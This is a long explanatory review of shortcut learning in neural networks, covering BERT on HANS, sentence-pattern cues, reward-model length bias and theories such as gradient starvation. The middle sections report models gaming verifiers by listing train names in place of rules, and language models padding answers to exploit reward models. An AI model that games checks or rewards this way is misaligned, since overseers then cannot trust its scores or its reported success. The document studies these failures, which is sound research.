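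The researchers fine-tuned BERT, one of the best language models of the time, on MNLI. It scored 84% on the ordinary MNLI test. On HANS, it scored 95% to 99% where the rule gives the right answer. Where the rule is wrong, it scored 16% for shared words, 4% for unbroken runs and 16% for clauses. Guessing would give 50%. BERT got every example wrong when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise.

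The sentences were not too hard for people to understand. Linguists who labelled a sample were right 97% of the time, and crowd workers were right 76% of the time. The crowd workers did about equally well whether or not the premise implied the hypothesis.

Complete overlap occurs in only 0.6% of MNLI's training pairs, so BERT must have used other information as well, whether meaning or other cues, to reach 84% on MNLI. It also seems to have had the grammatical knowledge it needed, because an earlier study had found that it could tell subjects from objects in a different task. McCoy and colleagues concluded that the MNLI examples had not given BERT enough information to learn how to apply this knowledge. Similarly, the Waterbirds networks could recognise the bird but gave the background more weight.

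They then added 30,000 new pairs of the HANS type to the training data. BERT's score rose to about 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI score did not fall. Adding pairs could also create a new shortcut. In one run, the added pairs included passive sentences that did not imply their hypotheses but none that did. BERT then scored 0% on passive sentences that did imply their hypotheses, although it had classified all of these correctly before. It had probably learned that a passive premise never implies the hypothesis.

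### Sentence patterns and subject areas

Newer models can learn a cue that is harder to see than shared words. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sentence patterns, defined as sequences of parts of speech, such as an adverb followed by a verb and a noun. If most geography questions follow one pattern, a model may learn to give a geographical answer to anything with that pattern.

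The researchers fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on 21,606 statements built from Wikipedia facts. Each type of fact had its own sentence pattern. Statements about countries, for example, took the form "[place] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]". They then gave the models the same facts in their own pattern or in one from another subject area, with various changes of wording. The table shows the share of facts that the smallest and largest models completed correctly, with model sizes in billions of parameters.

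| Wording | 1 billion, own pattern | 1 billion, other area's pattern | 13 billion, own pattern | 13 billion, other area's pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% | 42% | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% | 40% | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% | 41% | 93% | 56% |
| Random words in the same pattern | 24% | 25% | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase in a different pattern | 53% | 44% | 84% | 50% |

Performance dropped about as much in the biggest model as in the smallest when the pattern came from another subject area. The biggest model handled paraphrases much better, but only when they belonged to the right subject area.

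The researchers illustrate the effect with the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", to which a model answers "France". The fine-tuned models seldom gave the right answer when random words filled the pattern, so this example is not typical of them. The high scores with antonyms are also weaker evidence than they seem, because one antonym version replaces "have a fundamental association" with "lack a superficial detachment", and the two reversals largely cancel out.

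A more serious problem with the design is that the researchers deliberately kept the statements vague, so that the words would not reveal the subject area. This left little besides the pattern to indicate which fact to supply. When a model received "Catalonia" in the pattern for categories, it answered "province" instead of "Spain". The researchers counted this as an error, but it is a sensible answer, since the statement required only something associated with Catalonia. The experiment shows clearly that models learn links between patterns and subject areas, but it is less convincing evidence that they ignore meaning when the meaning is clear.

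Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models on ordinary tasks, such as judging whether a short message is positive, negative or neutral. They treated the prompts with which a model answered correctly as belonging to the task's familiar patterns. They then replaced words with synonyms in both these prompts and the ones that had failed. OLMo 2 scored 85% with the reworded versions of the successful prompts and 48% with those of the failed ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%.

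Some of this gap would appear in any model sensitive to wording, because a synonym of a successful prompt is more likely to succeed than a synonym of a failed one. Shaib and colleagues call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they could not confirm that these models had trained on the data the prompts came from. They are also inconsistent about Llama 4 Maverick, listing it among the affected models in the abstract but attributing its steady scores to memorisation in the results section. They did not test models that reason at length before answering.

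### Changing the cue and keeping the meaning

An intervention test avoids much of this uncertainty because it leaves the question unchanged. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes such a test on an agent that could search the web or run code. During reinforcement learning, the experimenters added a meaningless tag that looked like a web index number to some of the factual questions, for which searching is useful. When they later added the tag to mathematics problems, their measure of needless search calls rose by 39.2 on GSM8K, a set of school problems, and by 19.9 on a second set.

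In the reverse experiment, a code-like tag in the mathematics training problems hardly affected how often the agent ran code on factual questions, even though the training data was just as imbalanced.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some travelling east and some west, and asked for a rule that explained the difference. A good answer might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. A program that checks only whether an answer sorts the given trains correctly will accept such a list, even though the list is useless for any other train. Helff and colleagues therefore changed the names, which makes a list fail but doesn't affect a rule about the cars.

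To detect this, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars, left their colours and other properties unchanged, and checked the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails. They found such lists in answers from the GPT-5 family and OLMo 3, but not in those from GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or Ministral. The developers of the GPT-5 family and OLMo 3 had used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the ones that pass.

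The models produced more lists on harder problems, with a total of 40 in the ten easiest levels and 458 in the ten hardest. More computation did not help. When the researchers raised GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from low to medium to high, the number of lists rose from 0 to 32 to 84.

These models differ in many ways besides their training method, so comparing them cannot establish the cause. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one model, changing only the checking program. The copy whose checker accepted lists produced them increasingly often, while the copy whose checker renamed the trains did not. This is strong evidence that the checker caused the behaviour, although it comes from a single kind of puzzle. The fault is closer to reward misspecification than to the CoinRun failure, because the first checker gave the lists full reward.

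Changing only the cue in an input can also help correct a model's reliance on it. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a second model to rewrite each input with the cue changed, then take a weighted average of the language model's predictions for the two versions. If the model gives a review a 90% chance of being positive with the cue and 30% without it, equal weights give 60% in both cases, so the cue no longer affects the prediction. They report that this works nearly as well as fine-tuning on balanced data, without access to the model's internals. But the best weights for the average depend on the original training data, which users of a model seldom have.

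### When the scoring network has the shortcut

A program can check a rule about trains but cannot easily check whether an answer is clear or helpful, so developers often use a reward model. It is like the one that learned from GPT-4's preferences in the cheese maze, except that it learns from people, who compare pairs of answers to the same question. Training raises the score that the reward model gives to the chosen answer relative to the other. The language model then trains by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as its reward.

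People may prefer longer answers because those answers tend to contain more useful information. If so, length predicts their choices, and the reward model can lower its loss by giving points for length itself. Suppose its score has become:

score = quality + (number of words ÷ 100)

A 200-word answer with a quality of 6 scores 8. If the language model pads it to 500 words and the quality falls to 5, the score rises to 10. Training will favour the padded answer, even though the people who made the comparisons might well have rejected it.

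The reward model has learned to treat length as a sign of quality, even if every label it was trained on was given honestly. Training the language model on this reward therefore favours padding. Because the padded answers are longer without being better, they weaken the original correlation between length and quality. The language model thus produces the distribution shift that makes the reward model fail.

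Researchers have seen this since they first applied the method to language models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews the evidence that reward models favour length independently of quality and that language models trained on their scores write longer answers. It cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning greatly amplified a slight preference for length in the human comparisons.

Recent reward models still tend to score longer answers higher. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.47 between an answer's length and its reward, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that longer answers always score higher. The experimenters expected little bias because the developers had trained these models to avoid it. The correlations alone do not prove that the models reward padding, since the longer answers may have been better.

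*DynaCF* (2026) tests reward models more directly. It rewrites the preferred answer in a pair to remove cues such as formatting, wordiness and tone while keeping the content, and leaves the rejected answer unchanged. If the reward model scores the preferred answer 3, the rejected one 2 and the rewritten one 1.5, its choice depended on style. The test records how much the score changes and whether the preference flips.

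To correct the length bias, *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small additional model to estimate how reward varies with length, without assuming the relationship is linear. In one experiment, the corrected reward model picked the preferred and rejected answers used to train a language model. The preferred answers were still longer than the rejected ones, but by noticeably less than with other methods. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) instead adds a term to the reward model's training to discourage reliance on spurious cues. Language models trained with this reward model won more comparisons than those trained with a simple length penalty.

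Correcting for length may shift the problem to another cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several such cues at once, so a language model that can no longer gain reward from length will exploit others. The most likely are agreement with the user's opinions and a confident tone. Developers who check only whether answers have become shorter would miss the change.

### What scale and pretraining have changed

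Larger models with broader pretraining have mostly overcome the simplest shortcut in HANS, but not all the related ones. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024), Yuan, Zhao and colleagues tested several models on samples from HANS. The table gives accuracy on pairs where the shortcut rule gives the wrong answer, with BERT's 2019 results for comparison. Some prompts included three worked examples from MNLI.

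| Model | Shared words | Unbroken run | Complete clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion, no examples | 40.0% | 46.4% | 25.4% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion, no examples | 40.7% | 53.8% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion, three examples | 75.3% | 59.5% | 33.1% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion, three examples | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4, no examples | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% |

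GPT-4 did far better than BERT without any fine-tuning for the task. The larger Llama 2 model did better than the smaller one without examples but much worse with them. With the same examples, the larger model scored 57.8% on a balanced sample of ordinary MNLI pairs, where always answering "entailment" would score 33%, so it was not giving that answer to everything.

Other results from this period also conflict on whether larger models rely less on surface cues. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, found that larger Llama 3.1 and Mistral models did better on HANS than smaller ones, provided the prompt included worked examples. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites a study in which GPT-3 did no better on HANS than the much smaller RoBERTa after both had trained on MNLI. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) reports that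 larger models were more likely to use a cue in a prompt's examples, even if it appeared only once. That may partly reflect their greater skill at finding patterns in prompts, which users often want.

GPT-4 was also vulnerable to irrelevant negations. When Yuan and colleagues added a clause such as "and green is not red" to the end of each hypothesis, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%, although the right answers should have stayed the same. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the drop from 31 to 23 points. Some of the drop may have come from the strangeness of the sentences rather than the negation, because accuracy also fell to 67.4% when the researchers added repeated phrases without negations, such as "and red is red".

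A test on current models found both progress and a remaining weakness. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from MNLI pairs, which makes many of them hard or impossible for people to label. They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

share kept = (accuracy without nouns − chance) ÷ (accuracy with nouns − chance)

The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model scored 89.3% on the full sentences. Without the nouns, it kept 70% of its advantage over chance, which put its accuracy between 72% and 73%. The 7-billion-parameter version kept 68%, so size made almost no difference. On ANLI, a dataset whose writers tried to fool strong models, the larger model kept only 19% of its advantage and the smaller one 14%.

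The models could have memorised MNLI, which has been public for years. To rule this out, the researchers made new pairs from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. They had 168 pairs in MNLI's style and 148 without its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. With the nouns removed from the pairs, all eight language models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style pairs (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). One of the eight was Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers.

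With the sentences intact, the same models were right on 93% to 98% of the pairs without the usual cues, so they did not need those cues to do the task. Removing the nouns shows what a model uses when the meaning is missing, and a person who had to guess might use a negation too. The researchers also found that the MNLI-style pairs lost their advantage when only nouns and verbs remained. They attribute this to the loss of cues such as "not", but deleting "not" also changes what a sentence means. There are few new pairs, and in most cases only one volunteer checked the label.

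## Why training settles on the shortcut

In many of the cases above, the network could have fitted its training data with the intended feature but relied on the shortcut instead. The data may not determine which of the two it uses. Training tends to strengthen the easiest feature first, and once that feature gives mostly right answers, little error remains for the network to learn another from.

### Underspecification

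*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that score about equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary details of the training then determine which of these networks it produces.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" gives the example of a standard epidemic model with an infection rate β and an average infectious period of D days. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.3 with β = 0.5 and D = 5, and also with β = 0.4 and D = 10. Both pairs fit the early data, but the model predicts that about 23% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair and 40% with the second.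 The pair that a fitting program finds depends on the value of D it starts from.

To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting values and other chance events in training. The copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test pictures, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated pictures.

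Their experiment with BERT concerns a shortcut more directly. They pretrained five copies from different seeds and fine-tuned each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All the resulting networks matched human ratings about equally well. The researchers then had the networks compare a sentence about a doctor or other worker walking with the same sentence about a woman and about a man. The difference between the two similarity scores correlated with the real share of women in each job, at 0.7 in some networks but only 0.3 in others. The networks therefore relied on gender to different degrees, even though they had the same training data and matched human ratings about equally well.

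D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural conflict. In a structural conflict, using the shortcut raises held-out accuracy, so the most accurate network has to use it. The coloured digits were a structural conflict, because colour agreed with the label more often than shape did. The stars and moons were underspecified, because shape and position both predicted the label perfectly.

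Underspecification explains how a network can learn a shortcut, but not why networks learn some features much more often than others. For example, if the outcome were due to chance alone, the agents trained to find a white line would have split more evenly between the white gem and the yellow line.

### A nine-to-one advantage

Simplicity bias, the tendency to rely on the features that are easiest to learn, could explain the uneven split. One reason a feature can be easy to learn is that its values in the input are large. Even a linear classifier with two weights shows this effect.

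Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. The shortcut feature always equals 3y and the intended feature always equals y, so both match the label perfectly. The classifier computes:

output = a × shortcut + b × intended

The classifier predicts +1 if its output is positive and −1 if it is negative. Multiplying the output by the label gives the margin, m = 3a + b. A correct prediction has a positive margin, which is larger when the classifier is more confident. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^−m), falls towards zero as the margin grows.

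Both weights start at zero. At each step, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how quickly the loss falls as that weight rises:

change in a = step size × 3 ÷ (1 + e^m)

change in b = step size × 1 ÷ (1 + e^m)

At the first step m is 0, so the divisor is 2. With a step size of 0.1, a becomes 0.15 and b becomes 0.05. The shortcut now contributes 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 to the margin and the intended feature contributes 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. The ratio is 9 to 1 rather than 3 to 1 because the larger feature gains weight faster and the classifier then multiplies that weight by a larger value. The updates to both weights have the same divisor at every later step, so the ratio stays at 9 to 1.

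Suppose the classifier gets an example with the label −1 in which the shortcut has the value +3 and the intended feature −1. The output is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. The shortcut outweighs the intended feature, so the classifier wrongly predicts +1. More training would only increase its confidence in that prediction.

We can also describe this result as max-margin bias, the tendency of gradient descent to find the classifier with the largest margin for a given overall weight size. Weights of 0.3 and 0.1 give a margin of 1, and their squares add up to 0.1. A classifier that used only the intended feature would need b = 1 for the same margin, and the square of that weight is ten times the sum for the other two.

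The ratio lasts because the shortcut has no exceptions in training. Suppose instead that the shortcut points the wrong way in 5% of the examples. After the first step, the ratio is still 8.1 to 1. But the loss on the exceptions stays high until the classifier gets them right, which it can do by making b more than three times as large as a. With enough training, this linear classifier will follow the intended feature.

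### Gradient starvation

The divisor in the two formulas also slows training. When the margin reaches 5, the fraction 1 ÷ (1 + e^m) has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.0067, so both weights grow about 75 times more slowly than at the start. At that point the shortcut contributes 4.5 to the margin and the intended feature only 0.5. Without the shortcut, learning would not slow this much until the intended feature contributed all 5.

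*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect. It described how, when one feature appears more often than another within a class, the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general definition, in which one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker in a two-class task with logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. The proof covers very wide networks, which behave almost like linear ones during training, and assumes that the sets of examples carrying each feature overlap slightly.

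Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a thought experiment about a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every diagram. A network that follows the arrows has no training loss. The diagrams still contain the information needed to learn chess, but there is no error left to learn it from. They argue that learning the arrows is harmless in itself, and that the problem is failing to learn chess as well.

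Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs:

loss = ln(1 + e^−m) + (λ ÷ 2) × output²

λ sets the strength of the penalty. On the coloured digits, the penalty raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network that saw the digits in grey. The penalised network had still learned the colours. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the misleading colours, its accuracy was 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network's. But its predictions from colour were much less confident, so the shapes could outweigh the colours when both were present. The 68.4% is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test data to choose the settings, as they did for the rival methods.

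A variant of the penalty raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA hair-colour classification from 40.4% to 83.2%. Group DRO, which needs group labels, reached 87.8%.

The penalty would not change the 9-to-1 ratio in the linear example. When the shortcut has no exceptions in the training data, every example pushes the two weights in the same proportion, and the penalty only makes them stop growing sooner.

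Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that gradient starvation can also be useful when new data resemble the training data, because the strongest features will keep working and a network that never learns the weaker ones has less opportunity to overfit.

### Varying ease and accuracy separately

The two features in the linear example were equally accurate. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when the easier feature is less accurate. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, they generated data in which they could vary a feature's accuracy, which they call predictivity, separately from its ease of use, which they call availability.

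The intended feature matched the label 90% of the time. The researchers made the shortcut no more accurate than that, but made it more available by multiplying its values by a constant. They then compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier, which also uses the shortcut to some extent, and counted only the network's additional reliance on the shortcut as bias.

When the shortcut and the intended feature were equally accurate, the networks relied more on the larger one. When the shortcut was large enough relative to the intended feature, they relied on it too much even when it was less accurate. In one set of experiments, where the shortcut was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the amplitude of the intended feature, deeper networks were more biased toward the shortcut.

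Linear classifiers showed relatively little bias, but adding a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Both of Hermann and colleagues' features were sometimes wrong, so the loss had a definite minimum. At that minimum, tripling a feature's size divides its weight by three and leaves its contribution unchanged. The linear 9-to-1 example gave a different result because neither feature was ever wrong. The loss kept falling as the weights grew, and the path of gradient descent determined their ratio. That example explains how an advantage can arise, but nonlinear networks can keep one in data where a linear classifier would lose it.

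The researchers repeated the experiment with pictures of a circle and a square, using the colour of each shape to represent one of the two features. An image network relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when it predicted the label less accurately than the smaller shape's. Classifiers may use backgrounds partly because they usually cover more of a photograph than animals do.

### A proof for the XOR model

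A feature can also be easy because using it takes only a simple rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that, under certain conditions, a nonlinear network will rely almost entirely on such a shortcut.

Each input in their model is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. This rule is called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone predicts the label, so a linear classifier cannot learn the rule. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label in most examples (the majority group) and has the opposite sign in the rest (the minority group). The remaining numbers are noise.

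The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of the inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise. It trains on logistic loss by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with a new random batch of examples at every step. The theorem concerns what happens as d grows:

| Group | Third number | Network's error |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Equals the label | Approaches 0% |
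| Minority | Opposite of the label | Approaches 100% |

An error of 100% is worse than guessing. It occurs because the network follows the shortcut in nearly every minority example, after about as much training as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

The proof follows the growth of each feature through training. At first both grow at similar proportional rates, but the shortcut has a head start of a factor of roughly √d, or about 100 when d is 10,000. The network soon classifies the majority group with large margins. The gradient then shrinks, as in the linear example, and the growth of the XOR feature slows exponentially.

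The theorem requires very small starting weights, large batches and a fairly wide hidden layer. Its most restrictive assumption is that the minority group's share of the data falls faster than 1 ÷ ln(d), so it approaches zero as d grows. The result also applies only at a particular stopping time, so the network might still learn XOR if training continued.

### Early and late layers

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured how different parts of image networks contribute to shortcut learning. They trained some networks on clean data, where the shortcut was useless, and others on skewed data, where it nearly always matched the label. They also divided each network into six blocks of layers and built hybrids whose early blocks learned from one kind of data and whose later blocks learned from the other. They scored all the networks on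 clean data.

Two comparisons separate the effects of the early blocks:

- Encoding is how much the error falls when the early blocks learn from clean data while the later ones still learn from skewed data. A large fall means that the skewed early blocks had been making the shortcut easy to use.
- Forgetting is how much extra error remains when the early blocks learn from skewed data and the later ones from clean data. A large remainder means that the early blocks no longer supply the intended feature well.

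The researchers added one block at a time to the early part and recorded how much each addition changed the result. The table gives these changes for ResNet-18, a small convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, as a share of the total extra error caused by the skewed data. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Shortcut | Effect | Blocks 1–3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Last layer |
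|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pasted in the corner | Encoding | 39% | 46% | 16% | 0% |
| Digit pasted in the corner | Forgetting | 3% | 2% | 19% | 76% |
| Background in Waterbirds | Encoding | 37% | 27% | 35% | 0% |
| Background in Waterbirds | Forgetting | 2% | 3% | 29% | 67% |
| Gender in CelebA | Encoding | 7% | 23% | 65% | 6% |
| Gender in CelebA | Forgetting | 1% | 3% | 16% | 80% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that shallow layers mostly encode the shortcut and deep layers mostly forget the intended feature. All their results on forgetting clearly support the claim about deep layers. The claim about shallow layers is less well supported, because the gender shortcut was encoded mainly in the fifth of the six blocks. Gender in a face is a more complicated pattern than a pasted digit, which earlier layers can detect.

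"Forgetting" is also a slightly misleading word for what happens in the last layer. On Waterbirds, the skewed data raised ResNet-18's error from 2.1% to 18.2%, but training only the last layer on clean data would have avoided about two thirds of that increase. The earlier layers must therefore still have supplied much of the intended feature, which is why retraining the last layer can work so well.

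No single block accounted for the whole effect in any of the four network designs tested. The dataset and the design together explained more than 80% of the variation in where encoding happened. A remedy that changes only certain layers may therefore need adjusting for each new task.

### When the shortcut loses

In the XOR model, the shortcut can lose its hold if exceptions make up a fixed share of the data. Suppose they make up 10%, and let g be the shortcut's contribution to the margin in the majority group. The majority examples strengthen the shortcut and the exceptions weaken it:

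push from the majority = 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^g)

push from the exceptions = 0.1 ÷ (1 + e^−g)

The two pushes are equal when g = ln 9, or about 2.2, and the shortcut then stops growing. Each push is 0.09 at that point. Both groups still strengthen the intended feature, with a combined push of 0.18, down from 0.5 at the start of training. If exceptions make up only 1% of the data, the combined push at the balance point is about 0.02.

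LaBonte and Muthukumar used a simplified calculation of this kind, for a single hidden unit, to estimate when XOR overtakes the shortcut. By their formula, this takes XOR more than four times as long when exceptions are reduced from 10% to 1%. They have no full proof for a fixed share of exceptions, but in simulations with inputs of 100 numbers, some hidden units learned XOR once exceptions were common enough, while others kept the shortcut. Results from the coin-collecting agents also suggest that a small share of exceptions can be enough, since agents learned to pursue the coin when only 2% of their training levels had it in a random place.

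Training can also settle on the more accurate feature if the shortcut is not easy enough to learn to make up for its lower accuracy. Hermann and colleagues' networks relied on the less accurate feature only when it was sufficiently larger than the other.

The training method also affects whether a network relies on the shortcut. Li and colleagues found that a network trained on coloured digits learned the colours early, and that the digits became dominant only later. Using smaller batches reduced the network's reliance on colour, while adding random noise to the pictures increased it. In their theory, computing each step from all the training data favours the shortcut, whereas small random batches favour the intended feature. However, the theory assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each feature, so it doesn't explain how the network learns to detect the intended feature.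 The network in the XOR theorem also trained on random batches and still followed the shortcut, so random batches don't always prevent it.

### Whether simplicity bias is the main cause

These theories broadly agree that networks learn easy features first, but differ over what makes a feature easy and why the network still relies on it at the end of training. Pezeshki and colleagues consider gradient starvation a leading cause when networks train with cross-entropy loss. Others emphasise max-margin bias.

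Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that max-margin bias is not the only major reason networks learn shortcuts. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In a very wide network trained on squared error, what the network learns splits into independent patterns, called the kernel's eigenfunctions. The network learns each pattern at a rate proportional to a number called its eigenvalue. If one eigenvalue is three times another, 10% of the error on the slower pattern remains when the error on the faster one has fallen to 0.1%.

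Lim and colleagues proved for linear networks that when most examples carry the shortcut, it corresponds to a pattern with a large eigenvalue. They also found that its influence can last after training has finished. In a simple case, the data form clusters whose centres lie at right angles to one another and at distance 1 from zero. The final weight for a cluster's direction is then, apart from its sign:

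weight = share of the examples ÷ (spread within clusters + share of the examples)

With a spread of 0.5, a cluster holding 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.47, and one holding 5% gets 0.09. With a spread of 0.001, both weights are close to 1. The common feature therefore keeps its advantage only when the examples within each cluster vary. The researchers report that this advantage can remain even when a method such as spectral decoupling controls the margin.

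Lim and colleagues' result seems to contradict Hermann and colleagues, who found little shortcut bias in linear models and regard it as an inevitable consequence of nonlinear ones. Part of the disagreement is about the baseline. Lim and colleagues' formula describes the linear function that best fits the skewed data, and Hermann and colleagues would not count reliance on a feature as bias if the best classifier relied on it too. The experiments also differed, because Lim and colleagues varied the share of examples that carry a feature and Hermann and colleagues varied the feature's size.

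The two theories also depend on different simplifications. Hermann and colleagues' proof assumes that the examples in each class lie close together. Lim and colleagues consider this kind of assumption risky because real examples are more scattered. Lim and colleagues' proofs cover only linear networks, although they report similar patterns in experiments with ResNet-18.

Ease of learning doesn't fully explain why training settles on the shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues' BERT networks had the same design and training data, but their reliance on gender varied widely with the random seed. The shortcut was equally simple in all the XOR simulations, but the network learned XOR only when there were enough exceptions to the shortcut.

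## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the six cases. A pneumonia network represents the medical image readers, the Waterbirds network the animal classifiers, and BERT the language models.

| Case | Intended feature | Suspected or proven cue | What separated the two | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank detector | A tank | Weather, shadows or brightness | New photographs, according to the story | Legend |
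| Criminality classifier | A facial sign of criminality, which may not exist | Smiles, or another trace of the photograph's source | Nothing so far | Inference |
| Pneumonia network | Signs of disease in the lungs | The hospital | X-rays from a third hospital system; training sets with altered disease rates | External test and controlled changes to the training data |
| Waterbirds network | The bird | The background | The same birds on other backgrounds | Intervention test |
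| CoinRun agent | The coin | The right-hand end of the level | Levels with the coin elsewhere | Intervention test |
| BERT on sentence pairs | What the first sentence implies | Words that both sentences share | Pairs in which the shared words mislead | External test built for the purpose |

The evidence is strongest where researchers created the correlation themselves. Sagawa and colleagues chose the background for each bird, and Langosco and colleagues chose where to put the coin, so both teams could separate the cue from the intended feature. Such experiments provide little evidence about how often networks fail this way in ordinary use. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own examples, many of which they designed to produce the failure.

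In all six cases, a cue accompanied the right answer in most or all of the training data, and a held-out test could not reveal reliance on the cue because it contained the same pattern. Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for this failure in agents. Training must be varied enough to teach skills that still work in new situations, and some proxy must accompany the reward in training but not afterwards. They argue that almost every real task meets both conditions, so the outcome depends mainly on which features the network and the training method favour.

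The cases differ in how closely the cue matched the label. The coin was always at the right-hand end, and the source of a man's photograph always matched his label, so the cue worked at least as well as the intended feature on every training example. The hospital, the background and the shared words matched the label less reliably, so the training data contained some exceptions. Developers can give such exceptions more weight, as group DRO does, but if there are none, they must first collect or create some, such as levels with the coin in the middle.

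### Whether the input contains the intended feature

Breaking the correlation helps only if the network has something better to learn, and this is the most important difference between the cases. In CoinRun, the agent can learn to look for the coin because it is on the screen. Shah and colleagues repeated that experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent also ran to the end of the level. It seems to have ignored the coin, since it earned almost the same reward when they made the coin invisible. When they spread the training coins over the last fifth of each level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere. The Waterbirds network and BERT also improved once their training included enough examples in which the cue was wrong.

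A face may contain no sign of criminality. If so, the classifier's accuracy might fall to the level of guessing once researchers took every photograph under the same conditions and matched the two groups for expression, grooming and income, and this would be the correct result. A developer who responded by collecting more photographs would be looking for a feature that does not exist.

Medical images fall between these two cases. Some patients who test positive for COVID-19 have normal-looking lungs, so their X-rays may contain no sign of the disease. On those images, a network can lower its training loss only by memorising them or by using a cue such as which hospital took the X-ray. Labels from laboratory tests can therefore lead a network to use shortcuts, even though they are more accurate than a radiologist's reading of the X-ray.

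### A different definition of the same word

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus questioned whether the network in the tank story had made a mistake. In the passage that *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reprints, they compared the case to the "continue this sequence" questions in intelligence tests, which have more than one possible answer, though most people share a sense of which one is reasonable. If a network gives an unexpected answer, they wrote, one could equally say that it has been "acting on a different definition" all along.

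The yellow gem and the red line are a good example, because the agent could not have learned from its training whether colour or shape mattered.

The argument is weaker for CoinRun, because the reward function still applies when the coin moves, and by that measure the agent does badly. Its training did not show that the coin mattered more than the wall, but the designers had decided that it did before they tested the agent. The difficulty is greater for criminality than Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested, because courts and legislatures change what counts as a crime and no photograph can show which definition applies.

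Later experiments count against Dreyfus and Dreyfus's conclusion that a network must share the brain's size, architecture, initial connections, configuration and socialization to generalise as we would. Placing the coin at random in 2% of levels greatly reduced the CoinRun failure, and training BERT on 30,000 extra sentence pairs corrected its errors on the test that had revealed them. Neither network resembled a brain in most of the ways they listed. But each remedy settled one ambiguity that a person had already noticed, so the researchers were still judging which generalisation was reasonable.

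### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues use a distinction from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) to decide whether an agent has pursued the wrong goal or merely stopped working. One can describe a system as a device, by stating what it does in response to each input, or as an agent, by stating what it tries to achieve. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had drawn a similar contrast, noting that people find it more helpful to describe planets in the first way and animals in the second. *Agents and Devices* turns the distinction into a calculation that estimates from a system's behaviour which description fits better.

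The calculation starts with a trajectory, the sequence of situations and actions in one run. It then compares two probabilities:

p(agent) = sum over possible rewards of [prior weight of the reward × probability of the trajectory if the system pursues it]

p(device) = sum over possible fixed rules of [prior weight of the rule × probability of the trajectory if the system follows it]

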